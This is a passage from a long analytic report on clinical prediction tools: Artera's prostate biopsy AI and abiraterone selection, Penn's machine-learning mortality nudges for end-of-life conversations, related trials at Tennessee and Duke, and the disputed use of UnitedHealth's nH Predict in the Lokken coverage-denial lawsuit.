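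FDA's review relied on a study of 886 patients at three US sites. The 10-year risk of metastasis was 28.1 percent for patients rated high-risk and 3.3 percent for those rated low-risk. Only 72 of the patients were African American. Among men rated low-risk, African Americans had a 9.0 percent risk of metastasis, compared with 2.9 percent for everyone else. The numbers are too small to establish a bias, but the audit of the US cost score found the same kind of gap, where the same rating meant different things for different groups. The STAMPEDE analysis can't help settle this because the trials did not collect data on race.

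American patients get the abiraterone result from a different product with almost the same name. Artera (2025) added it to the ArteraAI Prostate Test in June 2025, a year before the full paper came out. *(Superceded, Too Long) Artera AI Prostate Test (Documents, Links)* (2026), a partly AI-written blog post on the test's regulatory history, says Artera runs this version in its own laboratory in Florida. US regulators have historically let laboratories sell such tests without FDA review, and Artera's guide states that the FDA has not cleared or approved this one. According to the post, Medicare patients pay nothing out of pocket for it.

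Artera sells the ArteraAI Prostate Biopsy Assay in Britain and the European Union, where it carries the UKCA and CE marks that medical devices need to be sold. *Artera Inc*, a listing by the UK trade association ABHI, says the assay estimates risk and predicts benefit from androgen deprivation therapy. Hospital Management's *Artera's assays receive CE mark* describes the European claims in similar terms. Neither mentions abiraterone, although Sectra's listing of the CE-marked version does. In 2025 James said that the test's existing approvals did not cover selecting men for abiraterone.

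### What an oncologist can check

Doctors cannot follow how the software gets from the image to the score. A pathologist can confirm that the slide is sharp and contains cancer, and an oncologist can verify the man's age, PSA and tumor stage. James told UroToday that "to a degree it's a black box" and that he had not yet had to explain it to a patient. He suspects that the score reflects how sensitive a cancer is to hormone therapy, and his team hopes to find the biology behind it by re-examining the stored samples.

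FDA requires the label of the version it authorized to describe where the software may fail and to tell doctors to use it alongside a complete standard evaluation. But that evaluation gives an oncologist little basis for disputing an abiraterone result. Suppose a man has a very high PSA and an aggressive-looking tumor but a low AI score. The oncologist may want to override the score, but clinical features like these did not identify who benefited in STAMPEDE. Deferring to the score means trusting a cutoff that nobody has tested on new patients. Researchers have studied in experiments how clinicians respond to such advice.

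Oncologists won't settle the disagreement through experience either, because if a man with a low score skips abiraterone and his cancer returns, they can't know whether the drug would have prevented the recurrence.

### Studies of the test in use

No study appears to have measured whether the abiraterone result changes doctors' decisions or improves patients' outcomes. A 2026 review, *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer*, calls AI pathology tests of this kind promising but "not yet fully deployment-ready." One concern is that trial archives may not reflect the many ways ordinary laboratories prepare and scan tissue.

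Several studies of the wider test are under way. According to the University of Oxford, researchers in Oxford, Bristol and Glasgow are evaluating it in NHS hospitals, starting with biopsy samples, in a study called Vanguard Path. The charity Prostate Cancer UK is funding the study with £1.87 million. In the United States, Artera enrolled the first patient in its DIRECT-AI registry in August 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *First Patient Entrolled in DIRECT-AI Registry for Prostate Cancer Study* (2026). The registry will examine how the test informs treatment decisions in routine practice. *A multicentre implementation trial of an Artificial Intelligence-driven biomarker to inform Shared* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Australian trial of the test in shared decisions about androgen deprivation therapy, not abiraterone.

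UroToday's *APCCC 2026 Debate* (2026) reports that one speaker argued against giving drugs like abiraterone to all men with high-risk localized cancer, and cited the STAMPEDE result as a way to choose among them.

NHS England probably could not use its own records to check whether men who turn down abiraterone because of a low AI score were right to do without it. It pays for the drug through its specialized cancer budget, and hospitals must register every patient they treat in its prior approval software, but a man who turns the drug down would probably never be registered.

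## Mortality predictions that prompt talks about cancer treatment near the end of life

In 2019 the University of Pennsylvania's health system began sending its cancer clinicians lists of patients whom a model rated at high risk of dying within 180 days. On the morning of the appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider asking what the patient wanted from treatment. The program does not recommend for or against any drug, but patients seem to have received less chemotherapy in their last two weeks of life after clinics adopted it.

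### From a prediction to a conversation

*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which oncologists identified fewer than half of the patients who would die within six to twelve months. Most people with cancer die without any record of a discussion about their goals.

The Penn model uses demographic details, other illnesses, laboratory results and some electrocardiogram data. Every Thursday it scores all patients with appointments the following week. Each clinician gets a weekly email with a link to a list of up to six of their patients with the highest predicted risk of death, excluding anyone below 10 percent. The list describes them as patients "who may benefit" from a serious illness conversation, and the clinician can tick a box to stop the reminder for any of them. The email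 also shows how many of these conversations the clinician recorded in the past four weeks and how that compares with colleagues.

A serious illness conversation is a structured talk about what the patient understands of the prognosis, what matters most to them and which treatments they would want. It can reduce spending without anyone recommending that treatment stop. Some patients who learn that they probably have months to live may prefer time at home to more infusions, while others may want every drug available. Spending falls if enough patients choose time at home who would otherwise have continued treatment because nobody asked what they wanted.

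The low threshold suits prompting conversations because a patient with a 10 percent risk of dying loses little by having one early. Using the same threshold to withhold treatment would do such a patient serious harm. Only 35 percent of the patients at or above the threshold died during the trial's follow-up.

### What changed when clinics adopted the prompts

Manz and colleagues tested the system in a stepped-wedge trial, in which every clinic starts without the intervention and the clinics switch to it in random order. The trial included nine clinics, 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. Two groups of clinics switched every four weeks, so the researchers could compare those that had switched with those still waiting. Clinicians in the waiting clinics received weekly emails comparing their conversation rates with their colleagues', but they did not receive patient names or reminders.

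In the first results, clinicians recorded conversations at 15.2 percent of appointments with flagged patients, up from 3.6 percent. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed the clinics for 40 weeks, covering 20,506 patients. The first two rows of the table show percentages of appointments, and the other rows show percentages of the patients who died. The odds ratios adjust for differences between clinics and periods, and a ratio of 1 means no effect.

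| Outcome | Without the system | With the system | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, flagged patients | 3.4% | 13.5% | 2.62 (1.84–3.72) |
| Conversation, other patients | 0.9% | 3.0% | 2.07 (1.52–2.82) |
| Chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% | 0.25 (0.11–0.57) |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% | 1.04 (0.54–1.98) |
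| Death in the hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% | 1.72 (0.70–4.24) |
| Hospice enrollment | 59.6% | 60.6% | 1.42 (0.78–2.59) |

The increase in conversations was large and lasted for months. The evidence on chemotherapy is weaker than the adjusted odds ratio suggests. Late treatment occurred in 24 of 231 control patients and 72 of 957 intervention patients, an unadjusted odds ratio of about 0.70 that could easily be due to chance. Adjustment is reasonable because the clinics treat different cancers and switched at different times, but here it turns a modest difference in odds into a fourfold one, based on only 24 late-treated patients in the control group. After week 16 every clinic was using the system, so there was no control group.

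*Spending Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Communication Nudges in Oncology* (Patel, Heintz and colleagues, 2024) examined the costs of 1,187 patients from the trial who had died by December 2020. In the last six months of life, adjusted spending was $75 a day lower in the intervention group (95 percent confidence interval, $14 to $136). That comes to $13,747 per patient and about $13 million for the whole group. Roughly $45 of the daily difference came from intravenous cancer drugs, and most of the rest came from office visits and other treatments such as radiotherapy. Spending on hospital stays, emergency care and hospice did not differ detectably.

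Ravi Parikh, who helped lead the research, told Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, that the savings were much larger than the team had expected from the drop in chemotherapy near the end of life. Parikh suspects that the prompts caused much of the saving but acknowledges that the pandemic may have contributed. Clinics moved from the control group to the intervention group during the study, so deaths in the intervention group tended to occur later in the study, and more of them occurred in 2020, when many patients were staying away from clinics.

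### Whether the ranking or the prompt did the work

The trial supports the combination of model, list, reminder, peer comparison and clinician. It can't show how much the model's ranking contributed, because no clinic received the same reminders with patients chosen another way. Manz and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that they could not separate the effects of these parts, and suggested that sending reminders by default may have mattered most.

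The ranking did separate patients by risk, since flagged patients were about ten times as likely to die during follow-up as the rest (35.2 percent versus 3.4 percent). Conversations also increased most among flagged patients, but clinicians received reminders only about those patients, so reminders based on a simpler list might have had a similar effect.

Clinicians recorded 1,262 conversations while the system was in use, 752 of them at appointments with patients the model had not flagged. Manz and colleagues think the lists may have led clinicians to make a habit of considering mortality in every patient they saw. The weekly emails could also explain these conversations, since their totals included conversations with unflagged patients.

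The fall in late chemotherapy is also hard to attribute to the ranking. Before adjustment, the rate fell less among flagged patients (from 8.3 to 7.2 percent) than among the others (from 12.9 to 6.3 percent). After adjustment, the effect was larger among flagged patients, but neither group's result was statistically significant on its own.

Clinicians' circumstances made a difference. Li, Manz and colleagues (2022), in *Oncologist phenotypes and associations with response to a machine learning-based intervention*, grouped the trial's 42 oncologists by how they worked. The share of flagged patients who had conversations rose from 3.1 to 20.7 percent among five specialists with few patients, but only from 2.3 to 7.6 percent among 28 busier specialists. The first group had only 139 flagged patients, but the gap fits the explanation that these conversations take time.

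To isolate the effect of the model's ranking, a trial could send every clinic the same reminders but draw some lists from the model and others from a rule such as cancer stage. To isolate the effect of the clinician's check, it could compare clinicians who may skip names with clinicians who must talk to everyone listed. The next Penn trial, reported in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, made neither comparison. It included 4,450 high-risk patients, and every group of clinicians received the model's names. Adding peer comparisons for clinicians made no difference by itself. Combining them with prompts to patients raised the conversation rate from 11.2 to 14.1 percent, but aggressive care near death did not change.

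### Similar systems since the Penn trial

A trial in Tennessee suggests that the arrangement can work without machine learning. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) used a score that adds up risk factors from national guidelines, so a committee could read the whole formula. The score selected 562 people with advanced lung or certain digestive cancers at 15 clinics. Unless their clinician objected within 48 hours, patients in the intervention clinics were referred to palliative care, which treats symptoms and distress alongside cancer treatment. A nurse then phoned to offer a visit.

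In the clinics with automatic referral, 43.9 percent of patients completed a palliative care visit, compared with 8.3 percent in the control clinics. Among patients who died, 6 of 92 in the referral clinics received cancer drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 14 of 87 in the control clinics, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Both groups' patients were selected using the score, so the trial tested the effect of automatic referral, not of selecting patients by score.

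Other attempts have had less effect. In three Australian hospitals, staff received alerts about patients at risk of imminent death or deterioration. *A cost-consequence analysis of a nudge intervention to improve hospital care* (2025) found no reduction in intensive care costs, length of stay or deaths in the hospital, although its estimate of the effect on admission costs was very uncertain. *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that prompting clinicians roughly doubled the odds of a conversation in randomized trials. But of the 19 studies that looked at palliative care referrals, only five found a significant increase. Prompts also had larger effects when combined with other measures, which again makes it hard to attribute the effects to the prediction alone.

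### Names that clinicians thought were wrong

Before the Penn trial, 15 clinicians reviewed 171 patients flagged by an older version of the model. *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Manz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the clinicians considered about 59 percent suitable for a conversation in the coming week. The model's average predicted risk was almost the same for the patients they chose (67 percent) as for the others (64 percent). So the clinicians were using something other than the predicted risk, though this doesn't show that their choices were better.

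In the trial, a clinician who doubted that a patient should have been flagged could tick the box or not raise the subject. Clinicians recorded no conversation at about 86 percent of flagged appointments. Manz and colleagues list possible reasons, including lack of time, conversations that clinicians did not record properly and patients whom the model had wrongly rated as high-risk. Their papers do not report how often clinicians used the box, so the results do not show how often clinicians deliberately overrode the model.

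The Tennessee clinics checked names more thoroughly. Research staff first compared each score with the patient's chart and removed people whose risk factors the software had recorded by mistake. Clinicians could then opt patients out if they gave a reason, and they opted out 31 of the remaining 296, most often because the patient's symptoms or condition weren't severe enough. Another 99 patients did not agree to a visit, about three times the number that clinicians opted out. Clinicians may have objected rarely because the referrals were sensible, but an unread message also counted as agreement.

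### Patients the list leaves out

As with the sepsis alarm, clinicians received no list of the patients the model missed. Of the 1,417 patients who died during the Penn follow-up, 622 (44 percent) were not in the high-risk group. The algorithm may not help patients whose predicted risk rises only shortly before death, according to *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization*. Medical records also contain little about how patients feel or what they can still do. Parikh, Hasler and colleagues (2022), in *Development of Machine Learning Algorithms Incorporating Electronic Health Record Data*, found that adding patients' own reports made predictions more accurate.

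The pandemic made the Penn model more likely to miss high-risk patients. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022) found a substantial and lasting fall in how many patients the model identified as high-risk. Patients were having fewer laboratory tests, which may have left the model without signs that they were getting sicker. Its overall ability to rank patients did not decline markedly. A hospital that monitored only that measure could have missed the problem, because even a small drop in scores takes patients just above a fixed threshold off the list. Clinicians would have seen shorter lists, which could just as well have meant that patients were healthier.

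Death is a safer target to predict than medical costs, which distorted the US care management score, because struggling to get care does not make people less likely to die. But the model still relies on tests and diagnoses that such people may lack. The Penn trial found no group in which the prompts failed, and their effect was stronger among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Those patients' conversation rate rose from 0.9 to 5.2 percent of appointments. In *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, Ganta, Kia and colleagues (2024) tested another model at Mount Sinai in New York on 43,274 patients and found no statistical evidence of racial bias.

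A score that a hospital buys may perform worse there than the vendor reported. Gensheimer et al. (2025), in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, tested a score from Epic, a large supplier of medical record software, on Stanford patients with metastatic cancer. They measured how often the score rated a patient who died within a year as higher risk than one who survived. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Epic had reported 86 percent for cancer patients, but the researchers found 73 percent, compared with 82 percent for Stanford's own model. Epic's score did better among the youngest third of patients (81 percent) than the oldest third (70 percent). The analysis included only 32 Black patients, too few to show much about differences by race.

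### A radiotherapy model that assigned extra visits

At Duke University, a model's predictions led directly to extra checks. In *System for High-Intensity Evaluation During Radiation Therapy (SHIELD-RT)*, Hong, Eclov and colleagues used the model to find patients with more than a 10 percent risk of needing emergency or hospital care during radiotherapy. They randomly assigned these patients to either the usual weekly check or that check plus a mandatory second one. Clinicians could add visits in either group, but could not skip the second check for patients assigned to it. Emergency or hospital care was needed by 12 percent of patients assigned to the extra check, compared with 22 percent of those assigned to the usual one.

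*Health Care Cost Reductions with Machine Learning-Directed Evaluations during Radiation Therapy* (Natesan, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the extra visits cost $155 per course of treatment and reduced average total costs from $3,110 to $1,494. The size of this saving is doubtful because its reported interval, $1,450 to $1,783, is far too narrow for the reported *P* value of 0.03. 2 Minute Medicine's *Machine learning algorithm shows limited capacity for reducing health spending* reports that only the savings on emergency and hospital visits were statistically significant.

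The Duke trial gives clearer evidence than Penn's that the intervention itself worked, because it randomized individual patients and changed only one thing. But it randomized only patients above the threshold, so it also does not show whether the ranking found the patients who would benefit most.

### Whether the prompts steer patients off treatment

Besides affecting the timing of a talk, a reminder that a patient may die soon might lead an oncologist to describe another round of chemotherapy less hopefully, or not offer it. Patients would have little chance to notice, because the lists went only to clinicians and the ethics board waived patient consent, judging the risk to be minimal. Clinicians looked better in the peer comparisons if they recorded more conversations, whatever the patients said in them.

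Defenders reply that the conversations are meant to find out what patients want, and that treatment without one often goes against their wishes. In Medical Xpress' *Machine learning-triggered reminders improve end-of-life care for patients with cancer* (2023), Parikh regrets that fewer than half of the patients had a conversation, because patients benefit when clinicians understand their "goals and priorities for care." Patients who want all possible treatment can say so, and clinicians will record it. If the conversations work as intended, a fall in chemotherapy means that some patients declined drugs they did not want.

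Parikh told Penn LDI that the team found savings in the intervention group whether or not a conversation had taken place, which complicates that reply. He suggested that the prompts may have led to more patient-centered decisions that clinicians did not document. That is possible, but the data would look the same if oncologists had withheld treatment without asking, so lower spending isn't evidence that the hospital followed a patient's wishes when no one recorded them.

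Neither Penn paper measured whether patients received the care they wanted, or how they felt. The Tennessee trial measured quality of life and whether patients felt heard and understood, and found no significant difference, but only 78 people completed a follow-up survey. It also found no difference in survival, with 31.1 percent of patients dying within 24 weeks in the intervention clinics and 32.7 percent in the others. This is some evidence that the referrals did not shorten lives, although a trial this size could miss a modest effect. To test directly whether care matched patients' wishes, a study would need to record those wishes, then count the patients who got more treatment than they wanted and those who got less.

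The same prompt could work differently depending on how providers are paid. Parikh points out that many of the Penn practices still had subtle incentives to give chemotherapy, which would have worked against any pressure to stop. Parikh expects the system to fit better where providers are paid for results rather than for each service. Those providers may also keep part of what they save, so they would have more reason to use the prompts and to welcome a patient's decision to stop treatment.

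## UnitedHealth's nH Predict and the length of nursing-facility stays

The Penn and Duke models prompted clinicians to give some patients more attention, while nH Predict helps an insurer's staff decide when to check whether a patient still needs the care the insurer is paying for. It estimates how long someone will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses the tool for members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which usually save money when stays are shorter.

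In November 2023 patients' families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, accusing it of letting the tool replace doctors' judgment. The company says that only physicians deny coverage and that these physicians do not rely on the tool. No court has decided who is right in the case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, so most of the public evidence comes from the two sides. The plaintiffs' complaint consists of allegations, while the company has supported its main account with sworn declarations, which carry more weight but still come from an interested party.

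### What the tool estimates

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), nH Predict estimates a patient's length of stay, how much physical function they will regain, how much therapy they will get, their chance of returning to the hospital and the help they will need at discharge. It also shows where similar patients went when they left, such as home. It uses data only from stays in skilled nursing facilities.

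The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), citing the news outlet STAT, says the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. The company denies the paragraph containing this description but does not say which parts it disputes.

The model predicts length of stay as a proxy for how long a patient needs care in a facility. Medicare covers a stay only while the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can practically get it only in a skilled nursing facility. A past patient may have left before that need ended because an insurer stopped paying, or stayed longer because nobody could help at home. If the database contains many stays that insurers cut short, the model will predict shorter stays for new patients. No public study appears to have tested how accurate the estimates are, or how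 well they match what patients need.

Even an accurate average would be too short for many patients. Suppose ten similar patients need 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 22, 26 and 35 days. The average is 18 days, but four patients need more, including one who needs almost twice as long. An estimate of 18 days is useful for planning beds and staff, but it is a poor reason to stop paying for any one patient's care.

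### Who can approve and who can deny

According to the company's sworn account, about 2,000 care coordinators work for naviHealth, all licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists. About 460 handle prior authorization for stays that have not started, and another 1,500 review patients already in a facility. Coordinators can approve care but cannot deny it. If they can't tell whether care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians with eight to twelve weeks of training at naviHealth. The medical director reviews the patient's records and applies Medicare's criteria.

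A coordinator alone can approve more days, but a denial also needs a physician's sign-off, which in principle favors the patient. The figures work out to about 16 coordinators per physician, but they don't show how carefully the physicians review cases, which depends on how many each one receives and how long they spend on them. The same staff also work on other insurers' plans.

The company says nH Predict helps coordinators prepare for discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. It says the tool also helps them choose the date by which they will collect the facility's records and either authorize more days or refer the case to a physician. The company stresses that the coordinator sets the schedule using clinical judgment.

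The company also says that coordinators have not used the tool for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that they used it before then. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) quotes a January 2022 company presentation that supports this. In the presentation's example, a coordinator runs nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in the hospital. In its declarations, the company says that medical directors never relied on the tool to deny prior authorization requests.

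### Where the two accounts conflict

In its most specific allegation, which comes from STAT's reporting, the complaint says naviHealth set targets to keep nursing-facility stays within 1 percent of the days the tool projected, and disciplined and fired employees who departed from the projections. Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) adds that the target was for 2023 and appeared in naviHealth's internal documents. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies these allegations without explanation. Lawyers wrote the answer, which, unlike the declarations, is not sworn testimony.

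| Point in dispute | Plaintiffs' allegation | Company's response | Court finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the estimate | It fixes the day payment stops | It helps staff plan discharges and time reviews (sworn) | None |
| Who denies coverage | In practice the tool does, because staff may not depart from it | Only physicians, without relying on the tool (sworn) | None; the court left this for later |
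| The 1 percent target | Staff had to keep stays within it | Denial (unsworn) | None |
| Discipline | naviHealth punished staff who departed from the tool | Denial (unsworn) | None; the court ordered the company to produce records |
| Access to the tool's reports | Staff refuse requests and call the reports proprietary | The tool gives information to facilities, patients and families (sworn) | None |

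If the target existed, it probably applied to an average across patients, because 1 percent of an 18-day stay is only about four hours. A coordinator with 50 patients projected to stay 18 days each, or 900 days in all, would be allowed nine extra days for the whole group. One patient who needed ten more days would exceed that allowance unless others left early. The coordinator could still approve any single request, but would have a reason to refer more patients to a physician. The target could therefore affect denials even if no one was required to follow the tool.

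The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in May 2022 at the age of 91. Both sides agree that his plan paid for nursing-facility care from July 1 to July 20 and not afterward. The complaint says he was still weak and relearning how to balance, and that his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died there a year later. The company says it does not know what the family paid. The medical question in his case is hard because someone may be unable to live at home and still not need the daily skilled care that Medicare pays for.

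The *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) lists ten stays for which the company stopped paying within three weeks, six of them after about 10 to 14 days. The plaintiffs take this similarity as evidence of the tool's influence. But according to the timeline in the plaintiffs' complaint, one of the ten, Darlene Buckner's eight-day stay, was in a hospital. Another included time in an inpatient rehabilitation facility, a more intensive setting where the company says under oath that it does not use nH Predict.

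The remaining cases could look alike because staff followed a formula or because reviewers often find that patients recover in about two weeks. Comparing the date of each denial with the date the tool projected for that patient would help show which explanation is right. If denials fell much closer to the projected dates than the patients' recoveries did, the company's account would be hard to believe.

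### How a review date can change the outcome

The tool could affect coverage even if the company's sworn account is entirely true. A plan keeps paying until someone reviews the case and finds that the patient no longer qualifies, so the timing of the review determines when the patient risks losing coverage.

Suppose a patient needs 30 days of care, the reviewing physician never sees the tool's estimate, and each review has a 10 percent chance of wrongly ending coverage. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong denial after *n* reviews is 1 − 0.9*ⁿ*.

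| Review schedule (invented) | Reviews before day 30 | Chance of a wrong denial |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on day 28 | 1 | 10% |
| Every week from day 7 | 4 | 34% |
| On day 14, the projected discharge date, then every three days | 6 | 47% |

The physician is equally accurate in every row. Real errors aren't independent, because a physician who finds a clear need for care on Monday will probably find it again on Thursday. The true differences would therefore be smaller, but they would go in the same direction, and an audit that reviewed the physicians' decisions one at a time would not detect them.

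The estimate could also affect which cases a physician sees. A coordinator may have more doubts on day 16 about a patient's need to stay if the tool projected 14 days than if it projected 25. If the coordinator refers the case, the physician may take the referral as a sign that the patient is ready to leave, even though the estimate helped to cause it.

The complaint's account of Glennette Kell, who had emergency surgery after damaging an artery in her leg, shows how a patient can win an appeal and still lose coverage after further reviews. On September 14, 2023, the company told her that coverage would end two days later. An independent reviewer reversed that decision on September 27, but the company had issued a second denial the day before. On October 5 it told her again that it was denying care, and on October 10 the same reviewing organization sided with the company. According to the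 complaint, Kell still could not walk and paid about $10,000 herself. The plaintiffs allege, and the company denies, that it tells staff to issue a new denial after every successful appeal.

Insurers have good reasons to review patients repeatedly and to use predictions to decide when. Patients recover, Medicare requires periodic assessments, and no insurer can examine every case every day. A review that comes too late can leave a patient in a facility longer than necessary because nobody has arranged help at home.

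An insurer could measure the tool's effect by randomly showing coordinators the estimate for some patients but not others, then comparing referrals, denials, days covered and returns to the hospital. UnitedHealth could also do a rough test with its own records by comparing denial rates before and after May 2023, when coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorization. That comparison would be less reliable from January 2024, when new Medicare Advantage coverage rules took effect.

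### Denial rates from 2019 to 2022

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff, working under Senator Richard Blumenthal, examined more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The table shows how often UnitedHealthcare denied prior authorization for care after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs' motion cites the 2019 figure from the Senate report.

| Year | Share of requests denied |
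|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7% |
| 2020 | 10.9% |
| 2021 | 16.3% |
| 2022 | 22.7% |

The denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. This is the strongest evidence in the report against naviHealth, which began managing these cases for UnitedHealth in July 2019. The company designed nH Predict only for this setting.

But naviHealth brought new reviewers and procedures as well as a new tool, and the denial rates don't show how much each contributed. Most of the rise came in 2021 and 2022, two years after naviHealth took over. The pandemic may have delayed the rise, since Medicare relaxed some admission requirements starting in March 2020.

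UnitedHealthcare was also adopting other automation. In early 2021 it tested a separate model for authorizing requests. Minutes of an internal meeting recorded faster reviews and more denials, and attributed the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. In April a committee approved another tool that saved six to ten minutes per request, although a doctor or nurse still had to verify the evidence. If automation raised the denial rate, nH Predict may not have been the main cause.

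The mix of requests may have changed too. LeadingAge's *Analysis Senate Report on MA Plans Reveals Troubling Data* says the nursing and home health providers LeadingAge represents had reported "huge increases in prior authorization requests overall." If many of the added requests were for patients with weaker claims to coverage, the denial rate would rise without reviewers becoming stricter.

Humana's records show that an insurer can increase denials by instructing its staff. Its denial rate for stays in long-term acute care hospitals, which treat very sick patients for extended periods, rose by 54 percent from 2020 to 2022, after training sessions on how to evaluate requests for such stays. The investigators could not tell how much Humana used predictive technology to deny care. They called the three insurers' figures troubling "regardless of whether" technology or human discretion had produced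 them.

The Senate rates cover requests to enter a facility, so they don't show how often UnitedHealth ended stays early. Most of the *Lokken* plaintiffs, however, say the company stopped paying during a stay. The plaintiffs blur this difference in their motion when they say that the company denied more than a fifth of claims in which doctors had found *continued* care necessary.

### What a 90 percent overturn rate would show

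The complaint says UnitedHealth knows that nH Predict "has a 90% error rate," a figure that has spread widely in news reports and on social media. It comes from a separate claim that over 90 percent of denials are reversed through internal appeals or by federal administrative law judges. The plaintiffs make that claim "upon information and belief," meaning they believe it but don't have direct knowledge of it. They also say only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal.

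The complaint's footnote for that second figure cites a KFF study of 2021 denials in Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare. People buy marketplace plans for themselves, mostly before they are old enough for Medicare. Appeals are far more common in Medicare Advantage. Potter's figures for 2023 are close to KFF's for 2024, with about 12 percent of prior authorization denials appealed and more than 80 percent of those overturned.

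Let *a* be the share of denials that someone appeals, *r* the share of those that are reversed, and *u* the unknown share of wrong decisions among the denials nobody appeals. If every reversal corrects an error and every denial upheld on appeal is right, then

share of all denials that are wrong = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*

With the complaint's figures, *ar* is 0.002 × 0.9 = 0.0018, so only 0.18 percent of all denials were shown to be wrong on appeal. The table applies both sets of figures to 100,000 denials, using 80 percent as the overturn rate for Medicare Advantage.

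| | Complaint's figures | Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 200 | 12,000 |
| Reversed | 180 | 9,600 |
| Upheld | 20 | 2,400 |
| Never appealed | 99,800 | 88,000 |
| Lowest possible share wrong | 0.18% | 9.6% |
| Highest possible share wrong | 99.98% | 97.6% |

So few denials were appealed that the complaint's figures are compatible with almost any error rate. If 10 percent of the unappealed denials were wrong, the overall rate would be 10.2 percent, and if half were wrong, it would be 50.1 percent. People may appeal mainly when they have a strong case, so the unappealed denials may be wrong less often than the appealed ones. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, so many wrong denials could go unchallenged.

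A reversal may not correct an error if it resulted from late paperwork or if UnitedHealth chose not to defend its decision. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth usually gives up or agrees to pay when a case reaches a judge, to avoid a ruling that would let patients take the company to court.

The plaintiffs' appeals don't fit a 90 percent reversal rate well. Independent reviewers upheld at least two denials each for Carol Clemens and Frank Perry, and Kell won one appeal and lost the next. These few people are not a representative sample, and reviewers can be wrong. Clemens fell at home three days after leaving the facility and was soon back in the hospital with bleeding around the brain.

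nH Predict estimates how many days a patient will stay in a nursing facility, so its accuracy depends on how close its estimates are to actual stays. Even a reliable error rate for denials would not measure that accuracy, because staff could use estimates that are accurate on average to justify bad denials, and physicians could ignore inaccurate ones.

A high overturn rate is still a good reason for an insurer to examine the denials nobody appealed. Independent clinicians could review a random sample of them, using complete medical records, to estimate *u* directly. The Senate documents show that in December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. Such a model could help the company correct likely mistakes before patients had to appeal. It could also identify mistaken denials that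 were unlikely to cost the company money because patients probably wouldn't appeal them successfully.

### What the court will decide

On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He allowed two contract claims to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth says in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make decisions about care, and the case now depends on whether the company kept that promise. In June, the judge confirmed that the claims are limited to breaches of those documents.

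The court can therefore decide the case without determining whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation or how often the company's denials are medically wrong. The plaintiffs could win without proving that any patient qualified for more days, and UnitedHealth could win by showing that physicians made the decisions, even if the tool influenced when they made them and which cases they reviewed.

UnitedHealth wanted to begin with evidence on whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the named plaintiffs. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused, and its *Order* (2026), issued on March 9, required a much broader search. The company must produce documents on how the tool works, why naviHealth developed it and whether it was meant to replace physicians. It must also produce its policies on nursing-facility claims since January 2017, over two years before it began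 using the tool, so that the plaintiffs can look for changes. Records of coordinators' and medical directors' pay, evaluations and discipline could show whether the alleged 1 percent target existed and, if so, how managers enforced it.

The order also covers UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board, including its members' names and its documents on nH Predict. The board is the company's equivalent of the committee that oversees the UK liver score, and it may have been able to see results across all patients. Its records could show whether anyone at UnitedHealth measured the tool's accuracy or its effect on denials. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, the company must also identify the staff who took part in denying coverage to 300 potential class members. The law firm says the evidence will not be public, although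 later filings may reveal some of it.

The court did not require UnitedHealth to produce the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, because it considered them irrelevant to the contract claims. That is reasonable if the dispute is about how employees used the estimates, but it means the plaintiffs can't rerun the model and compare its estimates with patients' needs, as the outside researchers did with the US cost score. The court also excluded records about rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals, because the plaintiffs had no evidence to counter the company's sworn statement that it does not use the tool there.

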